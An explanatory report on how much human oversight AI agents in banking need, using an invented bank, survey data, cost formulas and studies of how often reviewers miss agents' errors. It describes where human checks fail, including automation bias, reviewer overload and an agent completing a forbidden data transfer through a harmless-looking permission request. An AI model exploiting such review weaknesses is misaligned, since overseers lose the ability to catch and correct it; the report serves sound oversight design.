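# AI agents in trading, compliance, customer service and research: how much human control each needs

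## What the four kinds of agent do and what human oversight means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal. Banks, insurers and investment firms have begun to give agents work that staff used to do, including trading shares, checking payments for signs of crime, answering customers and researching companies. Human oversight is how people set, watch, approve, stop or correct what an agent does. Checks take staff time and slow the work, but they can catch mistakes that would cost somebody money, so a firm has to decide how much oversight each agent gets.

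### Four agents at one bank

Take an invented bank, Aldermere, on an ordinary Tuesday. It runs four agents.

At nine in the morning a pension fund asks Aldermere to sell 600,000 shares in a pump manufacturer before the market closes. That is about a tenth of the six million that change hands on a normal day. Offering them all at once would use up the buyers at good prices and push the price down, so the bank's execution agent splits the order into small ones. It takes in the client's instructions (a deadline and a lowest acceptable price) along with live prices and volumes. Its tools are a market-data feed and the system that sends orders to the exchange. It produces a few hundred small orders and a record of the price each one fetched. If the agent sells too fast, the pension fund gets less for its shares. A bad enough mistake also lowers the price for everyone else who holds or trades the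 share, including people with no connection to the bank.

The bank's monitoring software has flagged 400 payments overnight for the compliance agent to review. Each alert means that a payment matched a pattern typical of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. The agent reads the alert and the customer's file, searches the account history, company registers, sanctions lists and the news, and writes a case note that proposes either closing the alert or passing it to an investigator. If it closes a real case, the laundering continues to harm whoever the money came from, and the bank has to answer to the authorities. If it passes on an innocent one, an investigator loses an hour and the customer's account may be frozen.

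Another customer writes in the bank's app that she has paid the same £25 overdraft fee twice. The service agent reads her message, her account record and the bank's refund rules. It can look up transactions, pay refunds of up to £50 and transfer the chat to a member of staff. The agent answers her and, if it finds the second charge, refunds the £25. A false answer about a fee or a deadline would cost her money. A refund she wasn't owed would cost only the bank, though the losses would add up if the agent repeated the error over thousands of chats.

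The research agent works for an analyst who wants a report on that same pump manufacturer. It receives her question, several years of published accounts and transcripts of the company's calls with investors, and it uses a document search, a spreadsheet and a program that runs calculations. By late afternoon it has produced a twenty-page report with a profit forecast and an estimate of what the shares are worth. Suppose the agent mistook a one-off gain from the sale of a factory for ordinary income. The forecast then starts too high, which makes the valuation too high, but the report still reads smoothly. The analyst signs it, fund managers buy shares because of it, and the savers whose money they manage bear the loss.

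### Agents, older algorithms and chatbots

Computers were splitting share orders long before language models existed. A common rule-based algorithm follows the day's usual trading pattern. If a fraction w of the day's volume normally trades between 10:00 and 10:30, the algorithm sells w × Q shares in that half hour, where Q is the size of the whole order. If w is 6% and Q is 600,000, it sells 36,000 shares. A programmer wrote the rule, a colleague can read it, and the same inputs always give the same orders.

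An agent works in a loop instead. The language model reads the goal and the information so far, chooses a next step, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or gives up. Aldermere's execution agent might find a news story that the manufacturer has lost a lawsuit, drop the usual schedule and sell faster, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also makes the agent harder to predict. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking*, a blog post from a company that sells technology services to banks, contrasts older bots, which do a task the same way every time, with agents, whose behaviour is partly random; when several agents work together, the small uncertainties compound. An agent can also use the old algorithm as one of its tools, choosing the schedule and leaving the individual orders to the fixed rule.

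A chatbot that only answers questions produces text that a person has to act on. Without its refund tool and access to accounts, the service agent would be this kind of chatbot. It could explain how to claim back a duplicate fee, but the customer would have to make the claim.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and execute complex goals "independently". Most firms use the term more loosely. An agent that must wait for a person's consent at every step still plans and uses tools. The firm sets how independently the agent may act, and can change this without changing the underlying language model.

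### Forms of oversight and levels of authority

Human oversight is one of the twelve practices in the Financial Stability Board's guidance for financial firms. It takes several forms, and a firm can apply more than one to the same agent.

With a *human-in-the-loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. At Aldermere, an investigator reads every case note and approves the closing of every alert. An *approval gate* is the fixed point where the agent must wait for that approval. With *AI-in-the-loop*, the person runs the work and uses the AI for part of it, as when the analyst writes the report herself and has the agent check her arithmetic.

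With a *human-on-the-loop*, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. A trader is on the loop only while he is watching the execution agent's orders on a screen. With a *human-in-command*, people decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its limits, but do not oversee individual cases. The head of customer service who set the £50 refund ceiling never sees the £25 refund. The ceiling works only if it is enforced, so the bank builds it as a *hard limit*, a bound in ordinary software outside the agent, which the agent cannot change.

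A *kill switch* immediately halts an automated system and cancels its open orders or actions. If the trader uses it at eleven o'clock, the pension fund's order is left partly sold and somebody has to finish selling by hand. *Contestability* is the right of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed, as when a customer asks the bank to reconsider a refused refund. It helps only people who know about the decision, and the savers affected by the research report will probably never hear that an agent wrote it.

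Human-in-the-loop is probably what most people picture when they hear that a human should stay in control, but some firms doubt that it will survive. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants described the rise of agents as a challenge to the whole concept of human-in-the-loop, and several wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Firms have an obvious interest in cheaper checks, but the difficulty is real. The compliance agent may run thirty searches before it writes one case note, and a mistake in the fourth can determine the result, yet a person who approves only the note checks only the last step.

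Oversight describes what people do. The *authority level* describes what the agent may do, and there are four:

- Assist: the research agent collects five years of accounts in a spreadsheet, and the analyst draws the conclusions.
- Recommend: the compliance agent proposes that an alert be passed to an investigator, and a member of staff decides and makes the transfer herself.
- Act with approval: the service agent prepares a £200 refund, which it pays once a member of staff has consented.
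- Act autonomously: the execution agent sends its small orders without asking anyone, within the client's price limit.

At both middle levels, a person must act before anything takes effect, but the levels differ in whether staff or the agent carries out the action. A member of staff who has to make a transfer herself will at least open the file, whereas she can approve one with a single click. An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Aldermere's service agent can pay £25 on its own authority, needs consent to pay £200, and can only recommend how to handle a formal complaint. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), likewise sets out an "AI autonomy spectrum".

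### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey, 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT also gives shares according to how much the agents are allowed to do. The authority levels in the table's middle column approximately match the survey's own categories.

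| Category in the survey | Nearest authority level | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Assist or recommend | 80% |
| Executing actions within predefined rules | Act autonomously, inside narrow limits | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | Act with approval | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | Act autonomously | 2% |

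A firm can have several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 2% comes to about two firms. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Agents sent automated communications to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. Including plans for the same period, no more than 9% expected to have agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. Aldermere, where one agent trades and another pays refunds, has gone much further in using agents than nearly all of these firms.

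Agents carry out actions of some kind at 46% of the firms, but the 9% figure shows that these are rarely trades or payments, so most are presumably internal, such as changes to code, database entries and routine paperwork. The Financial Stability Board lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI in capital markets, and much of that technology is older than the language-model agent, so the figure for trades does not mean that people place the rest by hand.

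Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that British firms widely reported human approval and review before deployment, but much less often reported monitoring afterwards. DIGIT reports that around half of firms carry out ongoing monitoring and around half carry out periodic reviews, while 94% have a firm-wide AI policy. The lack of monitoring matters more as agents gain authority, because a person on the loop or in command relies almost entirely on it to oversee them.

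Two banks already use agents for decision support. Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce* ("AI agents already work in banks. People still keep a close eye on them") describes a group of cooperating agents at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain that analyse suspected debit-card fraud. Specialists still make the final decision. In 90 days the agents supported staff on more than 10,600 cases. Lloyds reports that over 90% of the recommended resolutions were accurate and that the number of cases in which staff changed the recommendation fell by 30%. That fall alone doesn't show whether the recommendations improved or staff began approving them without proper checks. At PKO Bank Polski, an agent launched in August 2026 sorts customers' letters by topic and proposes what to do next, which the bank says cuts handling time by up to 70%.

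Surveys elsewhere give very different numbers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes an industry moving towards "increasingly autonomous agentic AI systems". Cognizant, citing Cambridge research, says that 52% of financial institutions are actively adopting agentic AI. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, covers what appears to be the same survey and reports that over half of firms are experimenting with agents but only about 21% are past the pilot stage. If Cognizant and Burges Salmon are describing the same survey, more than half of the firms counted as adopting agents are still testing them.

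Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found that six (30%) were using agents and another 25% were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* ("Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry"). A study conducted from January to July of the same year for the research arm of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance found agents in use at 13% of institutions, according to HK01's report on generative AI in the city's financial firms, *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The regulator surveyed only large institutions, which may account for much of the difference.

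The surveys differ most on autonomy. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in Britain. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain so large a gap. More likely, the surveys define autonomy differently. The Alliance's survey may count an agent that acts unasked within fixed rules as autonomous, while the Bank and the FCA put it in a separate category. Comparing the 58% with the British figure for rule-bound action, 46%, reduces the gap from 56 percentage points to 12.

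All of these numbers have limits. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a digest for lawyers, points out that the British results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector, and firms that complete a long questionnaire on AI may well have more to report. The share of firms with agents also counts each firm once, whether it runs one agent or a thousand. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the British survey, and Infor.pl cites a Boston Consulting Group study in which agents made up no more than a tenth of the AI portfolio at 88% of the 26 systemically important banks studied. Most importantly, the share of firms with agents doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong, how many of the mistakes a person caught, or how long that person looked before approving the agent's work.

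## Which features of a task decide how much human control it needs

A firm deciding how closely to oversee an agent usually starts from two features of the task: how often it comes up, and how much judgement it takes. The common argument runs like this:

1. Checks take time, so the more often a task comes up, the more staff a firm needs to check every instance.
2. If a task needs little judgement, somebody can write down in advance which actions are acceptable, and ordinary software can enforce the rule.
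3. If a task needs a lot of judgement, no rule covers it well, and a person will decide it better than an agent.
4. Frequent tasks need little judgement and rare tasks need a lot.

The conclusion is that frequent tasks should run under limits set in advance, while a person decides the rare ones.

Technical papers and consultants' advice both tie human control to the features of the task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a way to build software around agents, lets routine work proceed without a person while it stays inside a declared "envelope" of permitted behaviour. The work pauses for review when human judgement would materially affect the safety or usefulness of the result. An article by the consultancy Ankura on Mondaq, a website for commentary by professional firms, recommends using rule-based automation for repetitive tasks and agents for complex, multi-step ones,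 and handing a case to staff when it becomes too complex, uncertain or risky. Ankura sells this kind of advice and gives no data to support it.

A frequent task can still need a lot of judgement. Share orders are frequent and mostly mechanical, and research reports are rare and need much judgement, but compliance alerts are frequent and need judgement too. A large bank gets hundreds of them, and for each one the agent has to judge something like whether a café owner's cash deposits match what his café could plausibly earn. No hard limit can settle that. If somebody could write a rule that separated the innocent deposits from the rest, the bank would already have put it in the monitoring software, and the alert would never have appeared.

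Some rare tasks need hardly any judgement. For example, once a year somebody loads a new fee table into the service agent's reference files. Anyone could check the numbers against the printed list, but if one is wrong, the agent will give a false answer to every customer who asks about that fee. The common argument doesn't help decide how much control this task needs, although a five-minute check by a person is obviously worthwhile.

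The assumption that a person will decide better than the agent can also be tested. Whether it holds depends on how many of the agent's mistakes a reviewer catches, which experiments have measured.

### Other features that matter

A human check can prevent a mistake only if there is time for it before the action takes effect. A small share order can go through within a fraction of a second of reaching the exchange. A customer in a chat will wait a few minutes, a compliance alert can often wait until the afternoon, and a research report can wait until next week. For share orders, then, the bank has to do most of its thinking beforehand or stop the agent after something has gone wrong.

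Actions also differ in how easily the bank can undo them. A sale on an exchange is final. The bank can buy the shares back, but only at whatever price sellers then want. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how hard the result is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. Requiring a manager's approval makes a bad payment less likely, but no easier to recover.

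Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state, and that an agent which takes irreversible actions may leave none. They see a similar problem with kill switches, because someone has to specify the triggering events in advance, which is hard to do when an agent works in unfamiliar situations.

Tasks that are otherwise identical can need different amounts of human control if their possible losses differ. For example, a $20 refund and a $500 refund involve the same rules and tools, and take equally long to check.

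Some tasks are much easier to check than others. Software can compare an order's price with the client's limit instantly, and a clerk can confirm a duplicate fee in a minute or two, but an investigator has to repeat part of the search to check a case note properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reading only the output. Tests before deployment aren't enough either, because nobody can list every sequence of steps that a flexible agent might take, and thorough tests of multi-step work cost more than most firms can afford. The paper concludes that people need to supervise agents while they run. This is practical for a research agent that works all day, but when an agent sends thousands of orders an hour, a person can at most watch totals and warning signs.

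Finally, errors can come singly or in bursts. A clerk who misreads a fee misleads one customer, but an agent with the wrong fee in its files misleads everyone who asks about it. If the bank runs fifty copies from the same files, all fifty make the same mistake. A reviewer who reads individual cases can deal with scattered errors, but in a burst, how soon somebody stops the agent matters most.

### Three formulas and an invented bank

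Three short formulas put most of these features together. The staffing formula gives the number of people a bank needs if they are to review every action:

Reviewers needed = actions per hour × minutes per review / 60

The break-even test shows whether those reviews are worth their cost. Review of each action pays when:

p·d·L > c + w

- p is the chance that the agent gets the action wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error.
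- L is the loss if the error gets through.
- c is the cost of one review.
- w is the cost of making the action wait.

Without review, an action with probability p of causing a loss L loses p × L on average. A reviewer prevents a share d of that loss, so one review saves p × d × L on average.

The stop formula is for bursts:

Loss before a stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to notice and halt

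Another invented bank is much bigger than Aldermere. Its figures, all in dollars, are also invented and don't estimate any real bank's error rates.

| Work | Volume | Time and cost of one review | p | d | L | Reviewers needed | Saving per review (p·d·L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share orders | 10,000 an hour | 2 minutes, $2 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | $500 | 334 | $0.0025 |
| Compliance alerts | 100 an hour | 20 minutes, $20 | 0.02 | 0.6 | $5,000 | 34 | $60 |
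| Customer conversations | 1,000 an hour | 3 minutes, $2 | 0.03 | 0.7 | $20 | 50 | $0.42 |
| Conversations with a $500 refund | Varies | 3 minutes, $2 | 0.03 | 0.7 | $500 | 1 for every 20 an hour | $10.50 |
| Research reports | 1 a day | 4 hours, $600 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $100,000 | Half of one person's day | $15,000 |

If we ignore the cost of waiting for now (w = 0), reviewing one share order costs $2 and saves a quarter of a cent on average. Over an hour, the bank would spend $20,000 to prevent $25 of losses. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only half a cent per order.

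Reviewing an alert costs $20 and saves $60, so the bank should pay 34 people to read all of them. If the bank followed the common argument and considered only the volume of alerts, it would let the agent close them under preset limits and lose $4,000 an hour compared with full review.

A three-minute review of an ordinary customer conversation costs $2 and saves 42 cents, but the same review saves $10.50 if the agent is about to pay a $500 refund. Review breaks even at a potential loss of $2 / (0.03 × 0.7), or about $95. The bank could therefore let the agent pay refunds below that amount by itself and require human approval for larger ones.

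The research report has the widest margin: $600 of an analyst's time saves $15,000 on average. She would cover her cost even if she caught only one error in fifty. But the calculation treats the report as a single action with a single review at the end, when the agent actually builds it in stages. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models work of this kind. The agent produces a draft at each of T stages, and a person can review only K of them, where K is smaller than T. The person chooses the set of review stages S that minimises:

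J(S) = L(S) + the sum of the review costs at the chosen stages

L(S) is the expected loss from any difference between the work and what the person wanted. It isn't the same L as in the break-even test. For Aldermere's report on the pump manufacturer, someone who checked the spreadsheet early might notice the one-off gain from the factory sale before the agent had built a forecast and a valuation on it.

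If the bank has too few reviewers for everything that passes the test, it has to choose between tasks. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for using review time where it improves the work most. Its example is a programmer who keeps rechecking reliable code and so has less time for fragile code. Dividing the savings in the table by the length of a review gives $62.50 a minute for research, $3.50 for large refunds, $3 for alerts and 14 cents for ordinary conversations. These figures assume that any reviewer can do any job, but a refund clerk can't value a company, so the bank has to make most of these choices within a department.

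### The cost of waiting

Review also costs money by delaying the order. The execution agent tries to sell when somebody is offering a good price, and that buyer may be gone two minutes later. If this delay costs an average of $1 an order, review would cost $3 in total to save a quarter of a cent. The delay alone would cost 400 times as much as the review saves.

Approval takes two minutes only if a reviewer is free. Ten reviewers can clear 300 orders an hour, so after the first hour 9,700 orders would be waiting, and the last would wait more than 32 hours, long after the market had closed. Delay can also create errors, because the prices the agent used to choose an order may be out of date by the time someone approves it.

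Other tasks leave more room for delay. Reviewing a compliance alert is worthwhile as long as the wait costs less than $40, and reviewing a $500 refund is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $8.50. For the research report, the limit is $14,400. The compliance margin could disappear in some cases. For example, if the bank holds a customer's wages while an alert sits in a queue, she may miss her rent.

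### What a burst costs

Suppose a faulty price feed causes a bank's trading agent to get every share order wrong, losing $500 on each. At 10,000 orders an hour, the bank loses about $83,000 a minute. If a trader needs ten minutes to notice and halt the agent, the loss is about $833,000. Software that halts it after five seconds limits the loss to about $7,000. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour.

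A slow agent can lose even more money. Suppose nobody reviews the compliance agent's decisions, and an update raises its error rate from one alert in fifty to one in ten. The extra errors cost an average of $400 per alert, or $40,000 an hour. If the bank finds out after three months (about 500 working hours), it has lost $20 million. The compliance agent takes a hundredth as many actions as the execution agent, but the bank took 3,000 times as long to notice its fault.

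Under the stop formula, the bank therefore needs a faster way to halt the trading agent. It can halt the compliance agent at any time, but first it needs a way to find out that something is wrong.

### Where the formulas fail

**Errors can share a cause.** An error rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean one bad order every ten trading hours. If the errors share a cause, it could also mean six minutes every five years in which all 1,000 orders are wrong, assuming 2,000 trading hours a year. Both patterns give the same p and the same result in the break-even test. But a sudden loss of $500,000 can be harder to absorb than the same amount spread over five years, and 1,000 bad orders in six minutes may move the share price, so that each one costs more than $500.

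Reviews are also more valuable when errors come in bursts, because a person who catches the first bad order can stop the other 999. The break-even test doesn't count this benefit. For the same reason, a bank can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a wrong fee affects one customer conversation in five, and an employee reads ten of the 1,000 conversations each hour. On average she will see two bad ones and catch 1.4 of them, so she should find the fault within about 45 minutes. Reading the sample takes her half an hour per hour of conversations, whereas reading all of them would take 50 people. Reviewing every conversation still isn't worthwhile, as the break-even test shows, but reviewing a sample can be.

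Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a term for errors that spread. They compare the harm per action with the cost of a review and use the ratio to decide where to place the approval gate. In their model, partial autonomy is best only when the harm per action is below the cost of a review and errors can spread. The bank should review everything if the harm is greater than the cost, and nothing if the harm is smaller and errors stay isolated.

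**The test can miss harms that fall on other people or have no agreed dollar value.** Suppose a missed laundering case does $5,000 of damage, of which the bank bears only $1,000 in expected fines and the victims bear the rest. If the bank counts only its own loss in the test, a review saves $12 and costs $20, so the bank stops reviewing alerts. Counting the full $5,000 raises the saving to $60, which is more than the review costs. There is no agreed dollar figure for the harm to a family locked out of its account for a week. Rather than invent one, a bank could, for instance, require a person's approval before an agent freezes any account, whatever the result of the test.

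**Reviewers get worse as they review more.** The break-even test treats d as constant. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled what happens when it varies. He simulated a reviewer checking actions drawn from a set of 125 that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous. An automatic filter scores each action for risk and selects which ones the reviewer sees. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

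In the simulation, sending more actions to the reviewer eventually made the system less safe. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the filter sent on only 64% of all actions. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% under full review.

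No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It therefore shows how fatigue could reverse the effect of review, but not how quickly real staff tire. He excludes bank fraud from his argument because the truth about a fraud eventually comes out, so a bank can measure whether the person or the software predicts it better. Many laundering cases are never confirmed this way, so the compliance desk is probably closer to the situation he has in mind.

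In the invented bank, reviewing alerts stops being worthwhile once d falls to 0.2, which is also Turan's minimum. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, based on the level of risk, and track signs of overload such as the age of the queue and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, it recommends that the firm slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This approach would suit compliance, but it wouldn't help with share orders, because the bank was trying to avoid slowing them down.

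### Freedom to decide and power to act

Besides using an approval gate to limit what an agent may do without asking, a bank can limit what the agent is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call these "two distinct levers". *Autonomy* is how far the developers intend the agent to run without its user's involvement. *Agency* is its capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

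Safin and Balta divide each setting into five levels. On their scale for agency, or power to act, an agent at the first level only reasons about text it has been given. At the second it has safe local tools, and at the third it has read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings. They argue that the two settings constrain each other in practice. When people are less involved, they correct fewer errors, so an agent with more freedom to decide should have less power to act, unless it is reliable enough to work without their corrections.

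This gives a bank alternatives to approving everything. One is *tool fencing*, a hard limit built into the tool, such as Aldermere's £50 refund ceiling. Another is *write staging*, where the agent's change remains a draft until somebody commits it. The service agent could enter a large refund as pending, and the compliance agent could mark an alert as provisionally closed. Staging works only if the underlying system can hold a draft or the bank can add a layer that does. A share order that waits in draft also has the same problem as one that waits for approval.

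Safin and Balta describe how these choices worked in a public office that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. In one version, an expert approved every email before the agent sent it. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped this approval gate and had the agent pass a document to an expert only when its confidence was low. They decided against write staging because the staff who received the emails could correct mistakes. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so their example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it worked.

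*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general case for matching control to risk and reversibility. It would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and have humans review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or in which the agent has low confidence. The break-even test mostly supports this. If the bank can undo an error cheaply, L is small, and reviewing the action beforehand is rarely worth the cost.

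Being able to undo an action helps only if someone finds the error in time. An investigator can reopen a closed alert with a click, but if nobody looks at it for three months, the money has probably gone. A bank that sorts actions by reversibility should therefore also ask how soon it would find out about an error.

A bank also has to keep better records when it gives an agent more authority. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses the same four authority levels as Aldermere and argues that the more authority an agent has, the more evidence the firm needs of how the agent reached its result, even if the model is identical at every level. In his experiment with credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor with only the updated model couldn't reproduce the original refusal. A bank that plans to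 correct an agent's decisions afterwards needs to be able to work out how the agent made them.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm if people act on its mistakes. Safin and Balta think an agent that watches and reports with almost no supervision is viable even under strict rules, because it can't alter any official record. Their example scans new legislation and posts summaries for staff. Aldermere's research agent can't buy shares either, but a wrong forecast in its report can still cost savers money. When a bank judges how much power an agent has, it needs to include what people will do with the agent's output.

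## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The break-even test for a human review depends on the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches. The invented bank assumed 60% for compliance alerts. In experiments, people supervising agents have often caught a smaller share.

Suppose Aldermere's compliance agent proposes to close an alert about a café owner's cash deposits, because the café's accounts show enough income to explain them. In fact the agent has opened the accounts of a larger café with almost the same name. An investigator has to approve the closure, and she will stop it only if she gets through five steps:

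1. She notices that the company number in the case note differs from the one in the customer's file.
2. She understands what this means: the income belongs to another business, so the agent's comparison is worthless.
3. She judges the case without it and concludes that nothing explains the deposits.
4. She has the authority to refuse, and her manager won't hold it against her.
5. She has time to do all this before the next case.

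If the reviewer fails at any step, the alert closes with her approval, and the bank's records look the same as they would after a proper check.

### Where checks break down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. The experiment produced usable results for 71 silent defects.

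| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Hardly anyone skipped the check altogether. The most common failure was to rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own code, neither of which was likely to reveal the problem. In five cases, the output on the participant's screen showed the problem, but the participant didn't recognize it.

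Participants also usually didn't realize they had missed a mistake. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A bank therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they checked properly.

Mistakes are even harder to notice when the agent's request for permission doesn't contain the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request seems fine because the recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. In the paper's experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four groups of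 20, and each group saw a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

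Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but after statistical adjustment the effect could be anything from a 20-point fall in bad approvals to a 4-point rise. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 bad requests with either of the fuller displays. An investigator who approves a case note based on thirty searches faces much the same problem.

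Experts in a subject also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The specialists caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off. In three real experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the AI agents' errors, though the agents caught many themselves. People do worst when someone is trying to fool them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested 303 participants, and only 8.6% noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

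These numbers are at best a rough guide to how well a compliance desk would catch mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight consists of artificial laboratory tasks or pure theory. The results may be too pessimistic, because a volunteer has less at stake than an investigator. They may also be too optimistic, because a reviewer who has learned that half the requests are bad will look harder than one who sees a bad request once a month.

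### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dell'Acqua ran a well-known experiment on it, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and he told them which. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and he reports that they were less accurate.

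His model explains why this could happen. A recruiter can check an application thoroughly at a cost C, measured as a fraction of what a right answer is worth to her, and she then gets it right. Let P be the probability, after she sees the AI's recommendation, that the applicant is good. She checks only if:

C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, she checks an application when P is between 10% and 90% and otherwise follows the AI. With a better AI, fewer applications fall in that range, so she checks fewer and misses any errors in the rest. The pair does worst when the AI is somewhere between useless, where she checks everything, and perfect, where she doesn't need to check.

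The data support this less clearly than the title suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated each group's accuracy from Dell'Acqua's results: about 72% without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The two AI groups differ clearly only on a second measure that accounts for the recruiters' confidence, and barely even there. Dell'Acqua had also described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers, and Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. The recruiters using it lost 11 points by disagreeing with it, so they would have done better on this task by accepting all its answers.

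*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before firms had today's kind of agents. It measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

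In one of those experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On another task, which used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust the AI.

So a bank gets the most from reviewers who can do the job better than the agent, and it will have fewer of them as agents improve. But these results are averages over whole tasks. A reviewer who makes the work slightly less accurate overall may still be worth her salary if she stops the few mistakes that cost the most.

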